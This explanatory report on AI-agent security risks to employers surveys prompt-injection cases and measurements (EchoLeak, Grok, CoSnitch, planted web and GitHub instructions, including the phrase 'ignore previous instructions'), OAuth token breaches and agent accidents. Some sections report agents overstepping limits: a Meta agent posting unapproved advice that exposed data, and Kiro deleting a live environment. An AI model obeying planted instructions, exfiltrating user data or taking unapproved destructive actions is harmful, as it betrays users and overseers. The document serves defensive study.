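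| Edge | The AI agent | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | The AI agent | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | The AI agent | None | $600 |

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. Forever Security is the only source for the findings about the other three products, which have no public record, although the rewards suggest that the companies accepted them. The attacker's extension had to be running in the victim's browser already. The Hacker News describes all five as demonstrations, not observed real attacks.

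The Reddit comment worked because the model treated data as instructions. The extension could send commands directly to the part that acts on them, so it would have had access to Chrome's camera even if the model had ignored every planted instruction. Google could fix its browser with an ordinary update, but no such update exists to stop the model from following instructions from the wrong source. Employers can also reduce the extension risk by controlling which extensions staff install.

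But AI can make an ordinary flaw more serious. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a highly privileged assistant could let attackers issue commands to the core of the browser. An extension that can alter the page that sends Comet its commands can read the user's files, which is more serious than altering a news site.

Many real attacks combine prompt injection with flaws in ordinary web software. In EchoLeak, the model followed an attacker's instructions, and mistakes in the web software then let the data out. SearchLeak also depended on a safeguard that acted too late. Microsoft could block both attacks by correcting the web software, without solving prompt injection. But the model would probably still follow the next attacker's instructions, and the data would be safe only until someone found another way to extract it.

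### The August 2026 reports

xAI's assistant, Grok, was still leaking data when researchers published an attack on it. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a user who asks Grok to summarise a web page containing encrypted instructions. Filters can't read them, but Grok can run code, so it decrypts them itself. It then seems to trust the result more than it would trust text on a page, because the result came from its own tool. It sends the user's chat history to the attacker without a click or a warning.

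Adversa told xAI about this in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August, the day before publishing its findings. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking the data when the article appeared. Two months is not especially slow, since Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and OpenAI took roughly seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak. But xAI had dismissed a similar warning in 2024, when it closed a report of a leak of chat messages and said there was no practical impact, according to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. The researcher had tested that leak on three volunteers' accounts, and it worked the first time on each.

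Adversa disclosed the attack so that others could build protections, but withheld the working attack text. It also used the method to jailbreak Google's Gemini, but that result provides little evidence about whether anyone's mail is safe. Adversa's success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply since June.

In the same week, Varonis reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that it called CoSnitch. Its researchers had asked Copilot about its limits, and Copilot explained each refusal. They used these explanations to build a link that ran a prompt as soon as someone clicked it. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the prompt could take data from the victim's Copilot conversations and from any connected email, files and calendar.

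Another part of CoSnitch used a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. The instructions would remain after a password change and a logout from every device, so the clerk's IT department would probably leave them in place if it treated the problem as a stolen account.

Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025. It scored the flaw 8.8 and fixed it on its own servers. Ars Technica, apparently writing about the same research, named Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise as the affected product, but the link TechRadar printed goes to Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot. A firm that had bought only the enterprise version therefore couldn't tell from these articles whether its staff had been exposed.

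### How much a demonstration proves

All of these demonstrations are good evidence that private data could be reached through a product people were using. Unlike the attacks in the Arena contest, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak also worked with the makers' defences in place. Companies have usually confirmed that a flaw is real when they fix it or pay a reward for it, so the evidence doesn't depend entirely on the claims of the people who found it.

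But one working attack doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Researchers publish when they succeed, and few describe their failures as Radware did. A demonstration also can't show how often criminals use the same method. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates controlled experiments, security problems observed in real products and confirmed incidents into different levels of evidence, and warns against reporting one as another. EchoLeak would probably count as a security problem observed in a real product, and would become a confirmed incident only if someone found a victim.

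News reports and databases don't always distinguish researchers' demonstrations from real attacks. The headline of Okemwa's (2026) Windows Central report on SearchLeak, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, refers to Varonis's researchers as "attackers". The OECD incident monitor's entry on Adversa's work, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), describes Grok's use as directly linked to harm, although Adversa was demonstrating the leak. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD cautions that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. Anyone who counts such entries to estimate how often firms lose data this way will overestimate it.

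The lack of known exploitation does not prove that nobody was harmed. EchoLeak included an instruction for Copilot to hide the attack's source, and ShadowLeak left no trace on the employer's network, so a victim might never have found out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that reporting to public incident databases is voluntary and that the reports usually leave out sensitive details, such as the agent's reasoning, that would show how an attack succeeded.

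Most of those who found these flaws also have a commercial interest in them. Aim Labs ended its account of EchoLeak by offering guardrails against that type of attack, and Radware invited readers to join a trial of its protection for agents. Varonis, Zenity and Adversa also sell security, and Brave competes with Comet for users. This gives them a reason to choose alarming examples and use strong language. Ravia, for instance, describes a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, meaning its protection against unauthorised changes. Microsoft rated the effect on integrity as low, and the US database lists it as none. The theft of data was the serious part, and all three sources agree on that.

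An employer can partly make up for the missing evidence by keeping better records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the organisations using agents keep activity logs and information about the tools each agent can use. If the clerk's firm had a log of the emails her assistant read and the addresses it contacted, it could search for the attacker's address once the flaw was disclosed and find out whether anyone had used the flaw against it. For an attack like ShadowLeak, the provider would have to supply that log.

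## Hidden instructions and data leaks found in the field

Researchers can count the instructions for AI assistants that outsiders have planted on public web pages, whereas demonstrations can't show how often this happens. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed examples, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and running some targeted searches. Most were meant to disrupt or deter programs that collect web pages in bulk, and only 13 were meant to steal information.

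### Searching the web for planted instructions

Most of the pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and searched about half of that edition for them. They also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers, which can find machines that no web page links to.

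The searches produced 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as attacks. Two reviewers grouped matches with similar wording and placement, opened representative pages in a browser, and checked the remaining cases one by one. They kept about half of the matches, those whose text instructed a machine. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, which is technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. That seems reasonable, since such phrases have no ordinary use there.

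The sites' own operators wrote about 78% of the instructions. Another 20% were in material such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and only 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. Attacks like Brave's demonstration, which used instructions in a Reddit comment, were therefore unusual in this collection.

| Purpose | Instances | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return a long list of random numbers |
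| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal information | 13 | Reveal your operating instructions |

Some instances count towards more than one purpose. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but many site owners may have wanted only to spoil the data of companies that copy their pages. The disruptive instructions included 157 that contained commands, such as one to delete a database. These commands would not affect an assistant that only summarises pages, but an agent that can run them might do real damage.

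About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person viewing the page. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, and others used tiny text or text in the same colour as the background. So the clerk couldn't protect herself by checking a supplier's page before her assistant read it. But about half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, which wouldn't reach an assistant that receives only the text of a page.

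The researchers gave 13 models pages containing 100 different planted instructions and asked for a summary. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for pages given as plain text, and 8% for small models reading plain text. It fell to 1.1% when the model got the page's HTML code, which can show that a passage is hidden. The HTML rate was lower partly because about a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly on pages too long for the model.

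In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. Obeying usually meant doing something minor, such as answering in German. None of the models had tools, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would have sent an email or deleted a file.

### The clerk's chance of meeting one

Dividing 15,387 instructions by 1.2 billion addresses gives about 13 per million. This isn't the chance that a page the clerk's assistant opens will contain one. For a start, 3,312 of the instructions came from the Censys and Shodan searches, not from the 1.2 billion addresses. The other 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, so the rate for pages in the crawl is:

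9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 per million

Suppose the clerk's assistant opened 50 pages a day, chosen at random from the crawl, on 250 working days a year. Of the 12,500 pages it read each year, it would open one with a planted instruction once every ten years on average. At a firm with 1,000 such clerks, the assistants would open about 100 a year. Only ten pages in the collection contained instructions to steal information. Even if all ten were in the crawl, the firm's assistants would open one of them about once every ten years.

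But people don't browse at random, and the 9,676 pages were on only 285 hosts. A single template containing a request for a story accounted for 1,463 pages on two hosts. An employee who uses one of those sites daily could encounter planted instructions all the time, while most employees would encounter none. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, although job boards and shopping sites had higher rates than other popular sites. The clerk looks up small suppliers, so her rate is probably higher than that of a colleague who mostly reads the news.

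An attacker can also lead an employee to a page with planted instructions, for instance by emailing her a link. Her risk then depends mainly on whether anyone wants to attack her firm. Most of the planted instructions in BrowseSafe++ came from live websites that Perplexity's browsing agent had read, so assistants do encounter them in ordinary use.

The rate may also have changed since October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious instructions in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025.

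### Hidden text on GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, is more like the clerk's inbox because anyone with an account can file an "issue", such as a bug report, and many projects have an AI agent that reads each new one. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined about 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes, and found hidden text for AI systems in 2,281 of them, or 16 per million. Only 43 of these were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items examined.

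The researchers first tried a phrase search on one month of material, but 116 of its 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. They then searched for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. Two language models screened this text, the researchers removed passages that projects' own templates had inserted, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items. The models had labelled 1,019 of these as attacks. The reviewers agreed on only 32, and found 11 attacks that the models had labelled as something else. Attack counts that come straight from an automated detector therefore call for caution.

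Two thirds of the findings were notes from projects to their own agents. In one project, an agent that starts a task posts a hidden note so that other agents leave the task alone. Another 15% of the findings restricted or exposed outside agents, often by telling them not to fill in a section that a person must write, and 16% steered what an agent wrote, including 43 requests to review code in Japanese. Between June and September 2026, the rate of hidden text in new issues and code changes rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. Nearly all of the increase came from projects' notes to their own agents, and attacks showed no clear trend.

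Deleting all hidden text from a project would end these legitimate uses. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's members write. An agent also needs to check who wrote a note, because anyone who can comment can type a similar one. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a genuine note, but one attacker claimed in an invented note that an issue had already passed review.

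Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to falsify its verdict. In July 2026, someone filed a seemingly ordinary bug report about Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. It contained hidden instructions for the project's own issue-sorting agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. The attacker had looked up which tool that agent used to run commands and named it in the instructions.

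Of the 43 attacks, 19 were against projects run by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and four were against Gemini CLI alone. The average of one in 3.3 million therefore greatly understates the risk to a prominent project and probably overstates the risk to most others.

The study doesn't show whether any of the attacks worked when the attackers posted them. The researchers replayed all 43 against five models, each with a set of fake tools and one chance to respond. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). The other four models carried out none, and no attack worked on any model after the researchers removed the hidden text. But projects tend to use small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue, so Luna's result may be the most relevant.

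Resisting an attack can also leave the user's request undone. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so it ignored the genuine request as well. An attacker who only wanted to stop an agent from processing a report might consider that a success.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, because six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a test has worked. Nakibly and Babo's finding that attacks are rare is more credible because it goes against the commercial interest of their employer, Radware, which sells security products.

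### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In late 2026, an official service of Alibaba Cloud, a major cloud company, sent a developer instructions meant for his AI agent, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro, had the agent use Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool, which controls a customer's cloud services through typed commands. After about an hour of normal work, requests to several services began to fail.

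Some of the failed requests returned a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. It claimed that an "analysis proxy" needed information about the client, and asked the agent to send:

- the computer's login name and the email address the developer used for his code
- the computer's public internet address and details of any cloud server it was running on
- the agent's name and model
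- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and permitted tools

None of this was necessary to answer the developer's requests. The last item could be especially useful to an attacker, who would learn what the agent can do and which rules it follows.

The developer tested whether someone had tampered with his copy of the tool or his connection. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, a digital proof of who runs it. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own address, and his computer had no extra certificate that would have let someone alter the traffic. The text came back only when a request included the exact string that identifies the official tool. He ran all these checks on his own computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

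Alibaba Cloud then confirmed in a statement on 2 December that it had sent the text. It said that a user's frequent requests through an AI agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, which was meant to separate suspicious traffic from ordinary use. The company said it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

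This doesn't fully explain why the developer also got the text in reply to a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account or computer, but The Hacker News couldn't determine whether it had. He sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any.

The company's stated motive resembles that of the many site owners who try to expose bots, but it asked for much more than they usually do. An employer that lets agents visit only approved addresses would probably have approved this one, because the agent needed it to do its job. The certificate proved that the text came from Alibaba Cloud, but not that an agent should obey it. The instructions here came from a trusted address, whereas the attacker in EchoLeak used a trusted Microsoft address to get data out.

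When employers apply Willison's trifecta or Meta's Rule of Two, they should therefore treat anything from outside the firm as untrusted content, even if it comes from a reputable supplier. The purchasing clerk's assistant may need to read a supplier's website, but it shouldn't follow instructions it finds there.

### Fake secrets sent to AI providers

Data can also leak after it reaches an AI provider, without any planted instruction. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested this between July and November 2026 by sending AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets, such as web links that existed nowhere else and keys to Amazon cloud accounts that Dragos was watching. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. If anyone later opened the link or tried the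 key, he knew which request had leaked.

Such a request may pass through several companies. A customer can use an AI router, a service that offers many companies' models through one account and forwards each request to a provider. That provider may run the model itself or resell another company's service.

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data leaked from at least three providers in ways that pointed to break-ins. In the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They also tried to add their own users to the accounts to keep access. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. The three providers didn't know until Dragos told them, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*.

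Other leaks required no break-in. Several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Moore put fake logins in otherwise identical requests, sent them to the same model through different resellers, and recorded which routes led to someone using the logins. He concluded that some resellers had passed prompts to people who then tried the logins.

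Privacy settings gave no visible protection either. Moore found that systems at a Chinese AI developer opened the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. The share was about two thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a promise not to store the customer's data. Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning the first company that receives the prompt.

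Moore later identified the developer as MiniMax, according to *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The links were opened only when requests went to MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models. This suggests a customer's privacy depends more on who runs a model than on who made it.

MiniMax said that its security system had stored links from messages and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it had since stopped this and deleted the links, and had found no evidence that outsiders had received customers' conversations. That could explain most of the visits, but it doesn't easily explain why one link appeared weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a workplace chat service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. In its statement, MiniMax didn't address that link or later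 attempts by unknown parties to download private code mentioned in the prompts.

The experiment found problems at hosting companies, at marketplace resellers and in one developer's own cloud. OpenRouter, a large AI router, removed three providers and took 125 routes off its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the providers.

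These results don't establish whether OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic leaks prompts in the same way, because none of these press reports lists every provider Moore tested. He recommends dealing directly with a major provider if a firm can't run a model on its own computers. Dividing the number of stolen keys by two million wouldn't give a leak rate, because Moore could detect a theft only when someone used what they had stolen. He would have missed a thief who read a contract in a prompt but ignored the key beside it.

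If the clerk uses ChatGPT through her firm's business account, her prompts go to OpenAI without passing through a router. A cheap add-on she installed to summarise contracts might send her prompts through one without her knowledge. Her employer would have to ask the add-on's maker which companies process the prompts, and whether a privacy setting applies to all of them.

### What field measurement misses

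Researchers can search public pages but not the clerk's email. An attacker who wants her firm's contracts might send one message to one person, and that message would never appear in Common Crawl or on GitHub. Common Crawl also misses most pages that require a login, such as the firm's purchasing portal.

CVs suggest that hidden instructions can be much more common in private documents than on public web pages. Nakibly and Babo cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that found them in about 1% of real CVs, more than 1,000 times the rate for pages in the web crawl. Job applicants have an obvious reason to influence an AI system that screens them, and they can guess that one will read their CV. They are trying to get an interview, not steal data, so the figure is weak evidence about data theft by email. But a supplier sending a quote has a similar reason to influence the clerk's assistant, and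 nobody has measured how often suppliers try.

Attackers can also evade the methods researchers use to detect attacks. The EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI, so a search for stock phrases would probably have missed it. The GitHub study would also have missed it if the email's text was visible. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss instructions that are disguised, placed in images or written in languages other than English.

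A site can also show an instruction only to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else. Alibaba Cloud's service similarly returned its text only to requests that appeared to come from its official tool, so a crawler without the right identifying string would have found nothing unusual.

The counts from the web and GitHub are therefore minimums, and nobody knows how far they fall short. An employer can get some evidence about its own systems by copying Moore's method on a small scale. Network Security Magazine advises firms to plant fake credentials and treat any use of them as a security incident. The clerk's firm could leave a fake key in her mailbox that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert would reveal a theft however the attacker had worded the email, but the firm wouldn't know whether the thief had tricked her assistant or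 stolen its token. A thief who took only the contracts would not trigger the alert.

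## Breaches and accidents at organisations

In two breaches, one in 2025 and one in 2026, attackers broke into companies that made AI products and stole the OAuth tokens those companies held for their users. They then used the tokens to get into other organisations, and did not need to deceive a language model in either breach.

### From an office tool to Vercel's systems

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had reached some of its internal systems by way of Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee had used. Vercel (2026) published its account in a security bulletin, and Context.ai published its own in *Security Update* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

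1. In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications.
2. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer of Context.ai.
3. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in the part of Amazon's cloud where it ran the suite. The intruder had probably copied the OAuth tokens of some users.
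4. The intruder used a token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, the package of mail, files and other services that Google sells to organisations, and took over the employee's account there.
5. That account led to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform, and from there to an internal Vercel environment.
6. The intruder then listed and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services.

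An OAuth token isn't a password, and neither company says how the intruder used one to gain control of the whole Google account. Someone who can read a mailbox can sometimes find login links or reset codes in it, which might explain how the intruder then got into the Vercel account.

It is also unclear how the intruder got into Context.ai. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Hudson Rock found that Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The employee had apparently been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock raised the infection as a possible origin of the breach, but Context.ai doesn't mention it in its statement.

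Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant such broad access. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but the claim is plausible, since the employee did grant the access and Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention any approval by an administrator.

When Context.ai found the intruder in March, it hired a forensic firm, informed one customer and shut down the office suite. It didn't learn until April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Shutting down a product doesn't by itself cancel stolen tokens, even those of employees who stopped using it months earlier.

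### What the intruder could read

Vercel encrypted all environment variables on its disks, but anyone with access to a project could view its ordinary variables, and so could the intruder. A customer's program could use variables marked "sensitive" while running, but Vercel's training material explains that nobody could view their values once saved, including the person who had saved them. Because both kinds were encrypted, the extra protection came from this restriction on viewing. In April, Vercel said it had no evidence that the intruder had got any sensitive values.

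In Vercel's bulletin, "non-sensitive" refers to the setting a customer chose for a variable, so a variable with this label could still contain a password, key or database login. Vercel told customers to treat any they had stored this way as potentially exposed and to replace them. Deleting the Vercel project wasn't enough, because a stolen key would still give access to the service it belonged to.

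Vercel said on 20 April that it would make "sensitive" the default for new variables. It has since replaced the setting with a choice between two types, according to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. That is probably an improvement, because a customer saving a password is more likely to choose "Secret" than to notice an optional switch.

Vercel hasn't said how many customers the breach affected. It first described them as a "limited subset" and later found a small number of other affected accounts. It also found a few customer accounts that someone appeared to have broken into separately, without going through Vercel. It declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026.

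The alleged seller of the data described a much larger theft. On 19 April, someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered Vercel databases, access keys and employee accounts for $2 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked*. The seller shared a sample containing details of 580 employee accounts. According to Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft*, nobody had verified the data, and ShinyHunters had reportedly denied involvement. A Google analyst thought the seller was probably an imposter trying to look more important.

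The seller's most alarming claim was that the stolen data included tokens for npm, a public library of code that programmers install in their own software. With the right token, a thief could publish a harmful version of a popular package. Vercel checked its packages together with npm, GitHub, Microsoft and the security company Socket, and found no tampering. This makes it unlikely that anyone published a harmful version, but it doesn't show whether the seller had any tokens.

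### Drift and hundreds of companies at once

The earlier breach began with Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to possible customers. Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they kept their customer records.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports what Mandiant, a Google-owned investigation firm, found about the break-in. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. When CyberScoop covered these findings in September 2025, Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

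Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), security researchers at Google, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. One series of requests counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in an account, and another copied up to 10,000 support cases at once. The attacker then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to Amazon and other cloud services.

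Companies presumably never meant to store such keys in Salesforce, but customers sometimes paste them into messages asking for technical help. Each stolen key could give access to another system. By late August, Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*.

The attacker also used Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the attacker couldn't have reached any other accounts at the same companies, because each token worked only for an account that someone had connected to Drift. At Vercel, however, the intruder got much further than the account the employee had connected.

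On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Google says the attacks then stopped. This protected every affected Salesforce customer at once. Companies that had connected Drift to another service with an API key, a fixed password for programs, had to cancel the key themselves.

Estimates of the number of victims vary. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". The Record omitted "potentially" and reported Google's figure as at least 700 victims, although an attacker who holds a company's token may not have used it. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", and SecurityWeek noted that Salesloft gave no number.

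### Which controls would have stopped the thefts

An employer could have used four common controls against these breaches, with quite different results:

| Control | At Vercel | At companies using Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Block the tool | Yes, if the block covered every unapproved app | Yes, but the company would have had to give up Drift |
| Require an administrator to approve connections | Probably | Probably not |
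| Grant narrower permissions | Perhaps | In part |
| Use shorter-lived tokens | Unclear | Only if the thief couldn't renew them |

A ban on named tools might not have helped Vercel, because its security staff would have had to know about a small product from another company. A rule that blocks every app until someone approves it would have stopped the employee from connecting it. The same rule would have done little about Drift, because companies had installed it on their own websites, presumably with approval from somebody with authority.

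Requiring administrator approval would have given someone at Vercel the chance to question why a consumer product needed access to everything, but it wouldn't have helped if the administrator approved such requests out of habit. Even a careful administrator had no obvious reason to refuse Drift in early 2025, because the attacker's activity in Salesloft's systems didn't become public until August.

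An employer can use a product and still limit its access. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but hadn't connected it directly to Salesforce, which it says significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. A company that needed the connection could have let Drift read only sales leads, so that a thief with the token couldn't have copied the support cases. At Vercel, narrower permissions would have reduced what the token could open. It's unclear whether they would have prevented the takeover, because nobody has explained how the intruder carried it out.

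Making tokens expire sooner offers limited protection. OAuth often pairs an access token, which opens the account and may expire within hours, with a refresh token, which lets the app get new access tokens without asking the user again. A short limit on the access token does little to stop a thief who can use the refresh token. The attackers stole Drift's refresh tokens too, according to The Hacker News (2025). Larsen and colleagues still advise companies to set time limits on Salesforce sessions, which would at least shorten the theft. For Vercel, neither company has published when the intruder stole and used the token, so it's unclear whether a limit of a week or a month would have been short enough.

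Salesloft's advice to customers suggests a fifth control, which is for services to reject tokens sent from unfamiliar internet addresses. All of Drift's genuine requests came from a known list of addresses, so Salesloft told companies to treat any other address as suspect. The attacker had used rented servers and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. With this control in place, a thief would need control of the AI company's servers to use a stolen token. The restriction doesn't inconvenience staff, but the AI company has to keep its list of addresses up to date.

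If the purchasing clerk's firm has approved ChatGPT, it is in a similar position to Drift's customers. Its administrator has let OpenAI hold a token that can read and send the clerk's mail, and the firm depends on OpenAI to keep that token safe. OpenAI is much larger than Context.ai and can spend more on security. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, another security company, told The Hacker News that AI agent companies hold many such tokens with wide permissions, and are usually young and without mature security. The clerk's firm is probably at greater risk from a small add-on that asks for the same permissions.

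### Two accidents without an attacker

An agent can also expose data or break a system when nobody is attacking it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, published in March 2026, describes one such accident at Meta and another at Amazon.

A Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer used one of Meta's own AI agents to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, according to NDTV. Another employee followed it, and for nearly two hours staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

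Meta confirmed the incident. It told Axios there was no evidence that any employee had accessed the data, and it told The Information, which broke the story, that "no user data was mishandled". The first statement doesn't rule out access that left no evidence. Meta could presumably check its access records, but it hasn't published them.

The agent gave bad advice, and a person acted on it by changing the permissions, as might happen with bad advice from a colleague. If the agent had asked before posting, the engineer might have spotted the mistake, but might equally have approved an answer that looked competent. A check on the permission change would have been more reliable, because it would have worked no matter who gave the advice.

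The accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is more disputed. Axios, citing the Financial Times, says that a person set an agent's permissions wrongly and the agent then deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives more of the newspaper's account. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and its changes didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

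Amazon blames user error, "not AI". It says a wrongly configured role affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted, and says it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told reporters that, by default, Kiro asks for permission before acting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

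These accounts are compatible. A person gave the tool too much access, and the tool then took a destructive approach to its task. Amazon is right that a careless engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it, while an agent can come up with the step itself. Broad permissions are therefore riskier with an agent than with a script, even when granting them is a familiar mistake.

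Amazon has since required a second person to review changes that need access to live systems. This suggests it saw the missing review as part of the problem. The same safeguard would suit a firm that lets an assistant edit shared contracts.

The Financial Times also reported another outage involving a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be accurate if the failure was in an internal system outside AWS, but outsiders can't check whether it was.

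These cases don't show whether agents cause more accidents than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, The Decoder reported. Nick Durkin, an executive at the software company Harness, told Axios that the engineering teams using AI most aggressively were having more failures and security incidents. Neither outlet published figures to support these claims.

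### Why losses from prompt injection are hard to count

The published accounts of these four cases don't mention a planted instruction, so the cases can't be used to estimate how much organisations have lost to prompt injection. There is no confirmed loss from EchoLeak, the Alibaba Cloud case or the attacks posted on GitHub. Victims could easily miss losses or keep them private, so the lack of confirmed losses doesn't show that they are rare.

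The Drift attacker left clues that a successful prompt injection might not. Some of the requests to Salesforce came from Tor, and some listed the software making them as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The attacker deleted the jobs that had run the searches, but couldn't delete Salesforce's logs. If a planted instruction makes the clerk's assistant copy the same records, the request comes from the assistant's usual address with its usual token, so a search for unfamiliar addresses would miss it.

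Even a firm that notices the loss may misjudge its cause. Suppose the clerk finds that her assistant has emailed a contract to a stranger. Without a record of everything the assistant read beforehand, the firm can't easily tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. It might correct the assistant's settings, apologise to the supplier and never look for the email that contained the instruction.

Companies often don't disclose breaches publicly, even when the cause is known. By September 2025, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the Drift breach had affected them (The Hacker News, 2025), about 3% of the 700 that Google had counted as potentially affected. Some of the others may have lost nothing or told their customers privately. The Drift thefts became public partly because Google, Salesforce and Salesloft could see the same pattern across many companies. If an attacker steals one firm's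 contracts through one email, that firm may be the only party able to report it, and it has little reason to do so.

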